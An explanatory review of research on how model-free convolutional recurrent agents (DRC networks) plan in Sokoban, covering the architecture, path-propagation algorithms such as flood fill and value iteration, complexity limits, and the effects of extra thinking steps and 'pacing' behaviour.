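# Planning by local path propagation in convolutional recurrent agents

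## The game, the network and the terms

In artificial intelligence, planning usually means choosing an action by working out where it and later actions would lead. Programs that plan are normally given a model of the world, which returns the next situation for any action, and a search procedure, which runs the model forward over many possible futures. Some neural networks are given neither but still behave much like planners. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained such networks on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and the best of them solved 99 per cent of unseen test levels after a billion steps of practice. In the same comparison, an agent with a built-in learned model of the game solved 84 per cent. This raises the question of what the better network computes when it plays, since it was given no model.

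Whether these agents plan depends partly on what counts as planning. Guez and colleagues judged it by behaviour: an agent that plans should cope with new layouts, learn from fairly little data and do better when it has more time to think. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, wanted evidence from inside the network. On their definition the agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, distinguish plans from search. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several candidate plans, partial or complete, predicting how they turn out and picking the best. A network could therefore hold a plan without having searched for it, and the studies agree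 much more about the plan than about the search.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account so far. According to the paper, the network stores planned moves on an internal map of the board and extends them from square to neighbouring square, outward from boxes and from targets, until the two ends meet. Following the argument requires some knowledge of the game and more knowledge of how this kind of network moves values around.

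### Sokoban and Boxoban

A Sokoban level is a grid of floor and wall squares with some boxes, the same number of target squares, and one player, the agent. The agent moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right. If it moves into a box, it pushes the box one square in the same direction. If a wall or a second box is in the way, nothing moves. It can't pull boxes. To solve the level, the agent must get every box onto a target.

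The game is hard because the agent can't pull boxes. To push a box left, the agent has to stand on its right. A box against a wall can therefore only slide along that wall, because the agent would have to stand inside the wall to push it away, and a box in a corner can't move at all. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) gives the corner as its example of an irreversible mistake, since the level can no longer be solved if a box is pushed into a corner without a target. Two boxes side by side along a wall also stop each other from moving. Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. His proof concerns boards of any size, so it doesn't establish how hard a small board is.

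Most of these studies use small levels from a generator that Weber, Racanière and colleagues wrote for *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017). It starts with a solid block of wall, hollows out corridors along a random walk, places the targets and the agent, puts a box on every target, and then plays the game in reverse, pulling boxes away. Every level has a solution because the generator works backwards from a solved position. It never removes the outer ring of wall, so a 10×10 level has an 8×8 playable area.

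Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2018) released the public set of such levels, Boxoban, in *boxoban levels*. Each level has four boxes and four targets. The set contains 900,000 "unfiltered" and 450,000 "medium" training levels, plus 3,332 "hard" levels. For the medium set, Guez and colleagues generated new levels and kept those that their own small network, with its memory wiped at every step, failed to solve in ten attempts. They filtered the hard set with a stronger network of the same family. The "hard" levels are therefore hard for this kind of network, but not necessarily for a person or a tree search.

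An agent that moves at random almost never solves a level, so Weber and colleagues added partial credit to the reward:

- −0.1 for every step, to encourage speed
- +1 for pushing a box onto a target
- −1 for pushing a box off a target, so that shuffling a box on and off earns nothing
- +10 for solving the level

The median unfiltered training level takes 30 moves to solve. An agent that solves it in 30 moves and never pushes a box back off a target earns a total reward of 4 + 10 − 3 = 11.

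### Learning without a model

Reinforcement learning adjusts a network by trial and error, with reward as the only guide. The networks here have two outputs. One is the policy, a probability for each possible move. The other is the value, an estimate of how much reward is still to come. During training the algorithm compares the return the agent actually got, $g_t$, with the value the network had predicted, $v_t$, and changes the policy's weights $\theta$ in the direction

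$$(g_t - v_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid x_0,\dots,x_t),$$

where $a_t$ is the move and $x_0,\dots,x_t$ are the observations so far. If things went better than predicted, the move becomes more likely; if worse, less likely. Later rewards count for less. With the discount factor of 0.97 per step that these groups use, a reward 30 steps away has about 40 per cent of its face value.

This training is model-free because it never requires the network to predict the next board. By contrast, the agent of Weber and colleagues contained a separate network trained to predict the next image of the game from the current image and a move, and the agent used it to predict several steps ahead before acting. If a model-free agent develops a transition model, meaning some representation of which state follows from which action, it does so as a result of being trained to collect reward.

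### Channels, kernels and recurrence

Inside these networks the board becomes a stack of grid-shaped sheets of numbers. Each sheet is a channel, with one number for each square. A convolution turns one set of channels into another by applying the same small rule everywhere: take the values on a square and its eight neighbours, multiply each by a weight, and add up. The nine weights form a 3×3 kernel. For a kernel $K$ and a channel $X$, the result at row $r$ and column $s$ is

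$$(K * X)(r,s)=\sum_{u=-1}^{1}\sum_{v=-1}^{1}K(u,v)\,X(r+u,\,s+v).$$

With several input channels, each gets its own kernel and the results add together.

A kernel whose only non-zero weight is a 1 on the left-hand neighbour copies every value one square to the right, and applying it again moves the pattern one square further. The kernels that lengthen a path are more complex versions of this one. Because the weights are the same at every square, a rule that the network learns in one part of the board applies to the whole board.

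A recurrent network takes its own earlier activations as input along with the new observation, so it can continue an earlier computation. The usual building block is the LSTM (long short-term memory), which has a memory store called the cell and several learned gates that control what enters and leaves it. The ConvLSTM, originally designed for forecasting rain, is an LSTM that uses convolutions, so its memory also consists of board-shaped channels.

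### Inside DRC(3,3)

Guez and colleagues' architecture is the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, or DRC. A DRC(D,N) network stacks D ConvLSTM layers and runs the whole stack N times before each move in the game. Each run is called a tick, and each move is an environment step. Most studies look at DRC(3,3). Anokhin and colleagues point out that this design combines two kinds of repetition: the ticks are repeated passes over the same observation, and the state kept between steps lets the network continue a computation as the game moves on.

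The version that Taufeeque and colleagues analyse works like this. At step $t$ an encoder, made of two convolutional layers with 4×4 kernels, turns the observation $x_t$ into 32 channels, $e_t$. Every ConvLSTM layer receives $e_t$ at every tick. Layer $d$ at tick $n$ also receives the hidden state of the layer below at the same tick, $h_{d-1}^n$, and its own hidden state from the tick before, $h_d^{n-1}$. From these it computes four sets of 32 channels. Each is a sum of convolutions with its own weights,

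$$a_g = W_{ge}^d * e_t + W_{gh_1}^d * h_{d-1}^n + W_{gh_2}^d * h_d^{n-1} + b_g, \qquad g\in\{i,j,f,o\},$$

and the layer then updates its cell $c$ and hidden state $h$:

$$i=\tanh(a_i),\quad j=\sigma(a_j),\quad f=\sigma(a_f),\quad o=\tanh(a_o),$$

$$c_d^n = f\odot c_d^{n-1} + i\odot j, \qquad h_d^n = o\odot\tanh(c_d^n).$$

$\sigma$ squeezes a number into the range 0 to 1, $\tanh$ squeezes it into −1 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies square by square. $i$ is the proposed new content, $j$ sets how much of it enters the cell, $f$ sets how much of the old cell stays, and $o$ controls what comes out. The bottom layer has no layer below it, so in place of $h_{d-1}^n$ it gets the top layer's hidden state from the previous tick. This is called the top-down connection. Every layer also gets a channel that marks the edge of the board with ones and has zeros inside.

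Taufeeque and colleagues apply $\tanh$ to $o$, a choice they call nonstandard. Guez and colleagues use a sigmoid there, as in an ordinary LSTM. A sigmoid gate can shrink a value but can't flip its sign, so an ordinary LSTM produces negative hidden activations only where the cell is negative. With $\tanh$, the current inputs can make an activation negative through the output gate, whatever the sign of the cell. This matters because negative activations in this network mark places where a path can't go.

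Taufeeque and colleagues ablated parts of the network by replacing a quantity with its average at the first tick of every step. Ablating the cell, supposedly the LSTM's long-term memory, reduced performance by 21 per cent, and ablating the forget gate $f$ reduced it by under 3 per cent. Ablating $i$, $j$, $o$ or $h$ left the network unable to solve any level. Most of what the network carries forward therefore travels in the hidden state $h$, through the recurrent kernels, so the kernels are the natural place to look for a planning algorithm.

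After the third tick, the readout flattens the top layer's hidden state into 10×10×32 = 3,200 numbers and passes them through 256 hidden units to get the move probabilities and the value. The connection from those numbers to the hidden units has 819,200 weights, 64 per cent of the network's 1,285,125 parameters. The three ConvLSTM layers have 446,400 between them, judging by the published counts for DRC(3,3) and the one-layer DRC(1,1).

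### How fast information can travel

A 3×3 convolution moves information by at most one square in any direction, diagonals included. Each layer update applies one such convolution, followed by operations that treat each square separately. With the top-down connection, the nine layer updates in a step form a single chain, which runs through layers 1, 2 and 3 at the first tick, then layer 1 again, and so on. The contents of the hidden state can therefore spread by at most nine squares per step. Without that connection, the longest chain would have only five updates.

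The encoder spreads information from the observation across nearby squares before the recurrent layers begin to propagate it. There is no nonlinearity between the encoder's layers, so its two 4×4 kernels and the 3×3 gate kernel that follows are equivalent to one 9×9 kernel. Each square therefore receives information from about four squares away at its first update.

Nine squares is enough to cross an 8×8 playing area in one step, but a route through winding corridors can be much longer than the distance between its ends. If the network builds a route by adding one square per convolution, a 27-square route built from one end takes about three steps at best.

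Taufeeque and colleagues report that on one 20×20 level the plan extended 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four steps. They may have meant four ticks, because the caption of the picture they cite places it at the first tick of the second step, which is the fourth tick overall. The plan could have extended at most 12 squares by then, so it would have been growing at close to full speed. Over four steps the maximum is 36 squares, which would make the reported growth seem slow.

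Two parts of the network are not bound by the limit. One is pool-and-inject, which Weber and colleagues introduced for a Pac-Man-like game where a distant ghost can matter. For each channel, it takes the maximum and the mean over the whole board, combines them linearly, and feeds the result back to the layer as an extra input at the next tick. This carries information across the board quickly but very coarsely. The maximum shows that some square is strongly active but not which one, so pool-and-inject can't convey the shape of a route. A network that Guez and colleagues trained without it learned more slowly at first but reached the same final performance. A network trained with pool-and-inject may still depend on it, however.

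The other exception is the readout, which connects every square to the choice of move. It comes after the recurrent layers and feeds nothing back to them, so it can't help build a plan. The convolutional layers accept a board of any size, but the readout's 819,200 weights require exactly 3,200 inputs, which ties the network to one board size.

### Two trained agents

Nearly all the evidence about internals comes from two DRC(3,3) agents. Bush and colleagues, a group centred on the University of Cambridge, trained one. FAR.AI, a research organisation in Berkeley, trained the other, which Taufeeque and colleagues study in their two papers. The two groups aren't fully independent, because Adrià Garriga-Alonso of FAR.AI is an author on all three papers. Both agents learned from the 900,000 unfiltered Boxoban levels, with the same family of training algorithm, but they differ in ways that affect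 later comparisons.

| | Cambridge agent | FAR.AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 8×8 grid without the outer wall, with seven yes-or-no channels for the contents of a square | 10×10 colour image, one pixel per square |
| Encoder kernels | 3×3 | two layers of 4×4 |
| Moves | four directions, or stay still | four directions |
| Cost per step | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Training | 250 million steps | 2 billion steps |
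| Unfiltered test levels solved | 97.3 per cent | 99.3 per cent |

The FAR.AI agent had eight times as much training as the Cambridge agent, and its penalty for a wasted move is ten times as large, at 0.1 rather than 0.01. Guez and colleagues had also listed the smaller penalty, although they say they follow the reward scheme of Weber and colleagues, where it is 0.1.

Researchers give the agents extra time to compute by adding thinking steps, in which the agent's chosen action has no effect and the network processes the same observation for three more ticks. The Cambridge group can do this by forcing their agent to stay still. FAR.AI's agent has no such move, so the experimenters discard the move it picks and show it the same board again.

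## What repeated updates between neighbouring squares can compute

Extra ticks can help a network only if applying the same small rule again improves its answer. Such rules are old and well understood. On a grid, they can measure distances, find the most rewarding route and join two points with a path, even though each update moves information no further than the next square. These results show what the Sokoban agents' kernels could compute in principle and where Sokoban requires more, but they don't show that training produced such a rule in the agents.

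### Flood fill

Suppose the agent has to walk to a target on a board with walls. Write 0 on the target. Then, round after round, give every blank floor square beside a numbered one that number plus 1. After $k$ rounds, every square within $k$ moves of the target holds its exact walking distance, and the agent can follow a shortest route by always stepping to a lower number. This is flood fill, which amounts to breadth-first search on all squares at once:

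$$D(s) \leftarrow 1 + \min_{s'} D(s'),$$

where $s'$ ranges over the floor squares next to $s$.

A simple convolutional network can compute this flood. One channel holds 1 on the squares that the flood has reached and 0 elsewhere. In each round, a kernel with 1s in the centre and on the four sides counts the reached squares among each square and its four neighbours. A steep threshold turns any count above zero into 1, and a large negative input on the wall squares keeps them at 0. The number of the round in which a square first becomes 1 is its distance from the target.

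The number of rounds depends on the longest route. On an open 8×8 floor, the flood needs 14 rounds to get from one corner to the opposite one. A corridor that winds back and forth across the same area can be 35 squares long, which requires 34 rounds. DRC(3,3) makes nine layer updates per environment step, so 34 rounds take nearly four steps.

Flood fill also works for a single box, with a slightly different rule. A box can move right only if the squares to its left and right are both floor, and a 3×3 kernel can check both at once. Running this rule backwards from the targets marks every square from which a lone box could reach a target, assuming the agent can always walk round to the correct side. A box on an unmarked square, such as a corner without a target, can never reach one.

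### Value iteration

Flood fill ranks routes by length alone. Value iteration ranks them by reward. It keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of the reward still to come from each square, and it updates every estimate from those of the neighbouring squares:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \left[R(s,a) + \gamma V(s')\right].$$

Here $a$ is a move, $R(s,a)$ is its immediate reward, $s'$ is the square it leads to and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Each move in these games has one result. If outcomes were uncertain, the last term would be an average over the possible next squares.

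For example, a corridor has five squares, A to E, with a target just to the right of E. Stepping onto the target earns 1 and ends the game, every other move earns 0, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. All values start at 0, and each sweep uses the values from the previous sweep.

| Sweep | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
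| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

In the second sweep, moving right from D is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and moving left is worth 0, so D gets 0.9. A sixth sweep changes nothing. The non-zero values advance one square per sweep, and a square $d$ moves from the target ends up with $0.9^{d-1}$. With one target and equally weighted moves, value iteration therefore finds the same distances as flood fill, but represents a distance of $d$ as $0.9^{d-1}$.

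Adding a second reward distinguishes value updates from a flood that spreads outward from each reward. Suppose stepping off the corridor to the left of A also ends the game and earns 0.7. A rises to 0.7 in the first sweep and B to 0.63 in the second, so the best move from B is left. The larger reward reaches C in the third sweep. In the fourth, B's options are worth 0.63 to the left and 0.729 to the right, so its best move changes to right. A keeps pointing left because 0.7 is more than the 0.656 available to the right. With flooding, each square would point toward whichever reward reached it first, so B would always point left. The same difference can distinguish a network that stores values from one that stores only the first path to connect, and this report later makes that comparison using the trained agents' activations.

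### Growing a path from both ends

A is five moves from the target, so a front that starts at the target and advances one square per update reaches A on the fifth update. If a second front starts from A at the same time, the two fronts occupy the neighbouring squares C and D after two updates and overlap on the third. For a route of $L$ moves, two fronts meet after $L/2$ updates, rounded up. With two fronts, the 34-move corridor takes 17 updates, or just under two steps of DRC(3,3).

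Computer scientists call this bidirectional search. Conventional programs examine one position at a time, and they usually search from both ends to reduce the number of positions they examine. On open floor, a flood of radius $d$ covers $2d^2+2d+1$ squares, and two floods of half that radius cover about half as many in total. If every position leads to $b$ new ones, the saving is far greater, from roughly $b^L$ positions to $2b^{L/2}$ for a path of $L$ steps. A convolutional network updates every square at every tick regardless, so searching from both ends saves it time but not work. Time is the scarcer resource because the network has only nine updates before each move.

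However, the fronts meet in the middle of the route, while the agent has to choose its move at the start. If the forward front has spread in several directions, information about which one led to the meeting needs another $L/2$ updates to travel back, making the total the same as for a single flood from the target. Two fronts save updates only if the forward one already follows one or two likely routes, so that the first move is probably right before the fronts have met, or if some other connection carries the result back faster than the kernels can. Taufeeque and colleagues describe selective growth of this kind in the FAR.AI agent, whose kernels lengthen particular paths. Selective growth leaves usable directions only along the route, whereas a flood leaves one on every square it covers.

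Growing a path backwards from a target also requires running the rules in reverse. This changes nothing for walking, because the agent can retrace any step. The reverse of a push is a pull. The agent can't pull, but a kernel can represent a pull as easily as a push. The level generator of Weber and colleagues also runs the rules in reverse.

### Networks with value iteration built in

Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, turned the value iteration update into layers of a neural network. A small convolutional network first converts a picture of the map into a reward map $\bar R$. A convolution then combines $\bar R$ with the current value map $\bar V$ to give one channel per move, and the largest number across those channels becomes the new value of each square:

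$$\bar Q_a = W^R_a * \bar R + W^V_a * \bar V, \qquad \bar V(s) = \max_a \bar Q_a(s).$$

The kernel for "move right" needs only a weight of $\gamma$ on the right-hand neighbour, which shifts the value map left and shrinks its values a little. The network repeats the two operations $K$ times with the same weights. It then takes the $\bar Q$ values at the agent's own square, and a final layer converts them into move probabilities. Tamar and colleagues chose $K$ in proportion to the size of the grid, so that information from the goal could reach every square. In their reinforcement learning runs they used 10 repeats on 8×8 maps and 20 on 16×16 maps.

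The network learned mainly by imitation, from shortest paths through random obstacles, and was tested on new maps. It reached the goal on 99.6 per cent of 8×8 maps and 97 per cent of 28×28 maps, while an ordinary convolutional network with the same training data dropped from 97.9 to 74.2 per cent. Part of the advantage came from repeating a single rule. When each of the $K$ repeats had its own weights, success on 16×16 maps fell from 99.3 to 95.6 per cent. With a fifth of the training data, the same change lowered success from 98.2 to 91.9 per cent.

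The design handles walls poorly. *Value Propagation Networks* (2018) points out that a convolution applies the same transition probabilities at every square, and *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) notes that every move is therefore available everywhere, including into a wall. Tamar and colleagues found that training had compensated for this through the reward map, which was strongly negative on obstacles, strongly positive at the goal and slightly negative everywhere else. The trained network penalised moves into walls but did not rule them out. This works as long as the penalty exceeds anything the agent could gain by cutting through.

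The original value iteration network fails over long distances. *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that on 35×35 mazes it never reached a goal more than 60 moves away. The paper attributes this to fixed kernels and a lack of depth, and changes both. Its version computes a separate kernel for each square from the patch of maze around it, and during training the answer is checked at intermediate layers as well as at the end. With 600 layers it solved 99.8 per cent of 35×35 mazes with routes of 200 to 300 moves. With 5,000 layers it solved 89 per cent of 100×100 mazes with routes of 1,200 to 1,800 moves. Depth alone wasn't enough, since a 600-layer network with the fixed kernel did much worse. The intermediate checks require the true length of the shortest path, which an agent learning from reward doesn't have.

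A result on a problem without a grid also supports the point about depth. In *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?*, Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues (2023) trained networks to find routes between cities on problems with fewer than ten cities. A network with three layers solved every test problem with ten cities, 30 per cent of those with thirty and 23 per cent of those with fifty. When the number of layers grew with the number of cities, the network solved all of them.

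The model closest to DRC in this line of work comes from *Gated Path Planning Networks* by Lee, Parisotto and colleagues (2018). They observed that a value iteration network is already a recurrent convolutional network, though an unusual one, because it takes a maximum where most networks use a smoother function and in effect stores only one number per square. They replaced the update with an LSTM. On 15×15 mazes with moves in four directions, the best LSTM version found the optimal path from 99.2 per cent of squares, compared with 93.9 per cent for the best original version. The number of repeats affected both versions. With 3×3 kernels, the LSTM version reached 66 per cent after five repeats and 97 per cent after twenty. Larger kernels needed fewer repeats, and with 11×11 kernels five were enough to reach 93 per cent.

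Lee and colleagues found that the LSTM's advantage grew as the training data shrank, although they had expected built-in value iteration to help most when data was scarce. They suggested that the original design may be hard to train. An LSTM with local kernels can therefore learn to find paths at least as well as a network with value iteration built in, but success rates don't show what it computes to find them. Its gates may help it handle walls. They multiply its signals by values that depend on the observation, so the LSTM can treat a wall square differently from a floor square even though its kernels are the same everywhere.

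### Why pushing boxes is harder than finding a path

Guez and colleagues tested value iteration networks on 32×32 grids with obstacles and on Sokoban. On the grids, the value iteration network solved 80 per cent after a million training steps, against 30 per cent for DRC(3,3). After ten million steps, the value iteration network solved 97 per cent and DRC(3,3) 99. In Sokoban, after a billion steps, the value iteration network solved 56 per cent, a plain convolutional network 92 and DRC(3,3) 99. Part of the gap may come from the training difficulties that Lee and colleagues reported. The method is also poorly suited to Sokoban, because a value map has only one number per square and the value of standing on a square depends on where the boxes are.

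Counting the positions shows the size of the mismatch. Ignoring walls, four interchangeable boxes can occupy the 64 squares of the playing area in

$$\binom{64}{4} = 635{,}376$$

ways, and the agent can then stand on any of the 60 squares left over. That gives 38,122,560 joint states. Value iteration over all of them would solve any level exactly, by the same update as in the corridor, with a whole arrangement of the board in place of each square. Walls reduce the number, but not to anything small: a level with 30 floor squares still has 712,530. The hidden state of DRC(3,3) holds 9,600 numbers on a 10×10 board, and its cells hold as many again. It has no room for a table of joint states. A search doesn't need the whole table, of course, only the states it visits, so the count by itself doesn't rule out a selective search.

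By contrast, a map that records whether to push one box up, down, left or right from each square has 64 × 4 = 256 entries, and four boxes need 1,024. These maps fit easily into the channels of a convolutional network, and local updates like those described above can fill them in. They are this small because they treat each box as if it were alone on the board, which causes several problems in Sokoban.

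Marking the other boxes as walls on the map rules out every route that would open up once they moved, while leaving them off allows routes that run straight through them.

The direction maps also don't show which box to push home first. For example, suppose the only route for box B crosses the target of box A. Each path is correct on its own, and pushing B home before A solves the level. If A goes first, it blocks B, and the agent has to push A aside and bring it back later, if it can. Mao and colleagues single out this ordering problem in their analysis of Sokoban. Their measure of difficulty includes how many objects a network must relate to one another at once. For finding routes between cities, that number stays constant however many cities there are. For Sokoban, they conclude that it has no upper limit even with a single goal, because no simple rule gives the order in which to clear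 several boxes that block the way. Their argument concerns how hard a general solution would be, and doesn't prove that no small network could work.

The agent's position also matters. Suppose a box has to go right and then down. The agent pushes it right from the left side, then has to get above it to push it down. This takes two moves if the square above and to the left of the box is floor. If that square is wall, the agent needs another way round, and the box itself may be blocking the only one. Even for a single box, an exact account has to track the box and the agent together, which makes 64 × 63 = 4,032 states instead of 64.

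An agent can tolerate much of this because it computes again after every move. Only the next push has to be right. If the maps are wrong about something twenty moves away, the agent has time to correct them as the boxes move, and a wasted walk lowers the score by only a few tenths of a point. Irreversible pushes are the exception, so levels where an early push rules out a later one are the best test of a planner that works box by box.

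### What the complexity result rules out

Only limited conclusions follow from the fact that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete. In *Sokoban is PSPACE-complete*, Culberson showed how to lay out a level that imitates a computer with a tape of $n$ symbols. The level has a solution exactly when the computer halts and accepts its input, and the number of moves in that solution grows in proportion to $n$ plus the number of steps the computer takes. Such a computer can count through every pattern on its tape before it halts, so some levels take exponentially many moves to solve, however well an agent plays. *PSPACE-Completeness of Sliding-Block Puzzles and Other Problems* gives another proof for boards without walls, where only the boxes block movement. Both proofs depend on positions from which the player can't recover.

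Deciding whether a level has a solution is easier than playing it, but even this is probably too hard for a network with a fixed number of channels and fixed numerical precision to get right on every level, if its number of updates grows only polynomially with the size of the board. An ordinary computer can simulate the network's entire run in polynomial time. If the network were right about every level, P would therefore equal PSPACE, meaning that polynomial time would be enough for every problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory. Few researchers believe this, though nobody has disproved it.

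But the same reasoning applies to any conventional search program that stops after polynomially many positions. It too must fail on some levels, even though it is searching. We therefore can't use the theorem, or failure on some hard levels alone, to decide whether a trained network searches or follows a rule of thumb. The locality of the updates doesn't cause the limit either, because with exponentially many updates, a convolutional recurrent network with enough channels could simulate the computer that Culberson's levels encode.

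The theorem also assumes that the number of boxes can grow with the board. With four boxes on a board of $N$ squares, there are about $N^5/24$ joint states, so a plain breadth-first search takes polynomial time, not the exponential time that the theorem concerns. There are about 416 billion states on a 20×20 floor, but at most 38 million on a Boxoban level, which a laptop can search. DRC(3,3) solves nearly all the unfiltered levels with nine layer updates per move and 19,200 numbers of memory, so its method must use far less computation than exhaustive search. It could be examining a small number of well-chosen positions, or drawing paths on the board without ever representing a complete future position.

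## What extra thinking time does to behaviour

A network that finds routes by repeating a local rule should play better when it can repeat the rule more often. Guez and colleagues tested for this improvement as one of their three signs of planning, along with coping with new layouts and learning from little data. To defend judging planning by behaviour, they described a hypothetical deep network trained to imitate a planning program almost perfectly. A definition that requires explicit look-ahead would exclude this network, even though its moves show the same foresight as the program's.

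### New layouts, small training sets and extra boxes

Guez and colleagues compared DRC(3,3) with six other networks on unfiltered test levels. Some were general-purpose designs. Others had a planning procedure built in.

| Network | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (deep, no memory) | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
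| Agent with a learned model of the game | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM without board-shaped memory | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC (built-in tree of possible moves) | 1% | 57% |
| Value iteration network | 12% | 56% |

DRC(3,3) learned much faster than the rest, but by the end a ResNet, which recomputes everything at every move, was only three points behind. High scores on unfiltered levels therefore don't require carrying computation over from one move to the next. Scores differed more on the hard levels. DRC(9,1), which runs nine layers once per move, had the best DRC result there, at 80 per cent. A conventional tree search that used a small DRC network to suggest moves solved 94 per cent, but it took ten hours, compared with less than 48 minutes for DRC(9,1).

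Guez and colleagues tested data efficiency by training networks on 1,000, 10,000 or 900,000 different levels. With 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3) did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels. For the smaller DRC(1,1), the gap was 33.5 points. If the networks were mainly memorising solutions, we would expect the larger one to have the larger gap. But the agents replayed their levels many times, so the experiment limited the variety of the training data, not the amount of practice.

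Guez and colleagues also tested the networks, which had trained with four boxes, on boards of the same size with seven. The performance of DRC(3,3) fell by 3.5 per cent and that of DRC(1,1) by 18.5 per cent. They cite a loss of 34 per cent for the agent with a learned model in *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The small loss for DRC(3,3) is good evidence that it had not memorised layouts, but it doesn't show whether the network searches over whole positions or draws a separate path for each box. Because the network applies the same weights at every square, a box-by-box method would carry over to seven boxes unchanged, and would fail only where the boxes got in each other's way.

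### The gain from thinking steps

To test whether extra computation helps, Guez and colleagues made trained agents wait for up to ten steps at the start of each level. Success rose by about 5 per cent for five DRC networks run on the same 5,000 medium levels. A plain LSTM did not improve, so memory alone isn't enough to benefit from waiting. But the LSTM was a much weaker player and may have had no useful computation to continue.

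Testing on medium levels probably made the effect larger. A network without memory between steps had failed on all of them, so they are more likely to be levels where computation carried over from earlier steps could help. On unfiltered levels, extra thinking time can add almost nothing, because FAR.AI's agent already solves nearly all of them without waiting.

Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the experiment with that agent and found a gain of 4.7 per cent on medium levels with six thinking steps. The gain declined slightly as they increased the number of steps to sixteen. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report the same gain but attribute it to showing the network the first observation ten times. Six is almost certainly right, because the earlier paper's breakdown of results at six steps gives nearly the same gain. Ten was the maximum that Guez and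 colleagues tried, so Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues may have confused the two experiments.

| Effect of six thinking steps | Share of medium levels |
|---|---|
| Solved only with thinking steps | 6.87% |
| Solved only without them | 2.23% |
| Solved both ways, with a higher return after thinking | 18.98% |
| Solved both ways, with the same return | 50.16% |
| Solved both ways, with a lower return after thinking | 5.26% |
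| Unsolved both ways | 16.50% |

Extra thinking time raises the success rate from 76.6 to 81.3 per cent. The agent solves about 29 per cent of the levels it would otherwise fail, and fails about 3 per cent of those it would otherwise solve. A search that compared plans accurately and kept the best one so far wouldn't start failing levels because it ran longer. The new failures may come partly from the unusual input of an unchanged board, which this agent saw during training only after a failed move, such as walking into a wall.

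Bush and colleagues found the same effect in their own, separately trained agent, which solved additional medium levels when they made it stay still for the first five steps.

### The premature first push

The levels that need more thinking steps tend to have longer optimal solutions. Taufeeque and colleagues examined the levels that their agent solves with six thinking steps but fails without any. Without thinking steps, the agent puts its first box on a target about four steps earlier than in the successful run. It collects an early reward but leaves the level unsolvable.

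In one example, without extra thinking time, the agent starts by pushing a box one square to the right. It then tries to push a second box onto its target, which cuts a third box off from its own target. After six thinking steps, the agent moves the second box to its target first, which leaves room for the other two. Bush and colleagues built levels around a similar trap, in which the agent can push a box straight onto a target at the mouth of a corridor, blocking the way in. Their agent couldn't solve any of these levels without thinking steps.

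Extra thinking time could help partly by stopping the agent from making a disastrous move in its first few steps. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that this can't be the whole explanation, because even without thinking steps the first box reaches a target after more than six steps on average. The argument is suggestive, but the agent can make a level unsolvable well before any box reaches a target.

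The second and third boxes also arrive later in the successful runs. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) report in *Pacing Outside the Box* that the fourth arrives sooner, but the LessWrong version, which has the same title, describes its timing as almost unchanged. The difference matters little, because an unsolved level never has all four boxes on targets at once, so there is no proper fourth arrival to compare with. The LessWrong version also notes that acting greedily may be sensible for an agent penalised for every step, since solving slightly fewer levels more quickly can earn more reward.

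### When the effect appears in training

Taufeeque and colleagues compared the agent's performance with eight thinking steps and with none throughout training. Most of the gain from thinking appeared within the first 70 million of the 2 billion training steps. On hard levels the gain grew a little more until about 200 million steps and then held steady. On medium levels it slowly shrank. The workshop version, *Planning Behavior in a Recurrent Neural Network That Plays Sokoban*, also reports this pattern for the comparatively easy levels.

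The FAR.AI group guesses that the network learns better rules of thumb for medium levels, including when to be greedy and when to wait. The gain from thinking could also shrink simply because the agent fails fewer levels without it, even if thinking remains just as effective on the levels it still fails. Between 100 million and 2 billion steps, success on medium levels without thinking rose from 47.9 to 76.6 per cent, which cut the share of failed levels by more than half.

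### Pacing

FAR.AI's agent can't stand still, so it can get more ticks before an important push only by making harmless moves. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that it sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box, which they call pacing. They counted 13,702 such cycles on the medium validation levels, after merging overlapping ones.

A loop of two steps gives the network six more ticks, but it adds 0.2 in step penalties and delays every later reward. On a level that takes 30 moves, discounting makes the final reward of 10 worth about 4 at the start, and the two-step delay lowers that by another 0.24. By this rough calculation, the loop is worthwhile if it raises the chance of solving the level by around ten percentage points, which is plausible on a difficult level and very unlikely on an easy one.

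Most pacing cycles begin within the first five steps of a level, when the network has had little time to compute and a bad push can still ruin the level. This timing is evidence against the explanation that pacing is just a mistake that training never removed. Six thinking steps at the start eliminate about 75 per cent of these early cycles.

In another experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues waited until the agent was about to begin a cycle of $N$ steps and gave it $N$ thinking steps instead. In at least 60 per cent of levels, the agent then made the same moves for at least 30 steps as it would have made after completing the cycle. For most cycles, then, the effect came from the extra time rather than the walking. However, only 82.4 per cent of runs had no further cycle in the $N$ steps after thinking, compared with 98.8 per cent after a real cycle.

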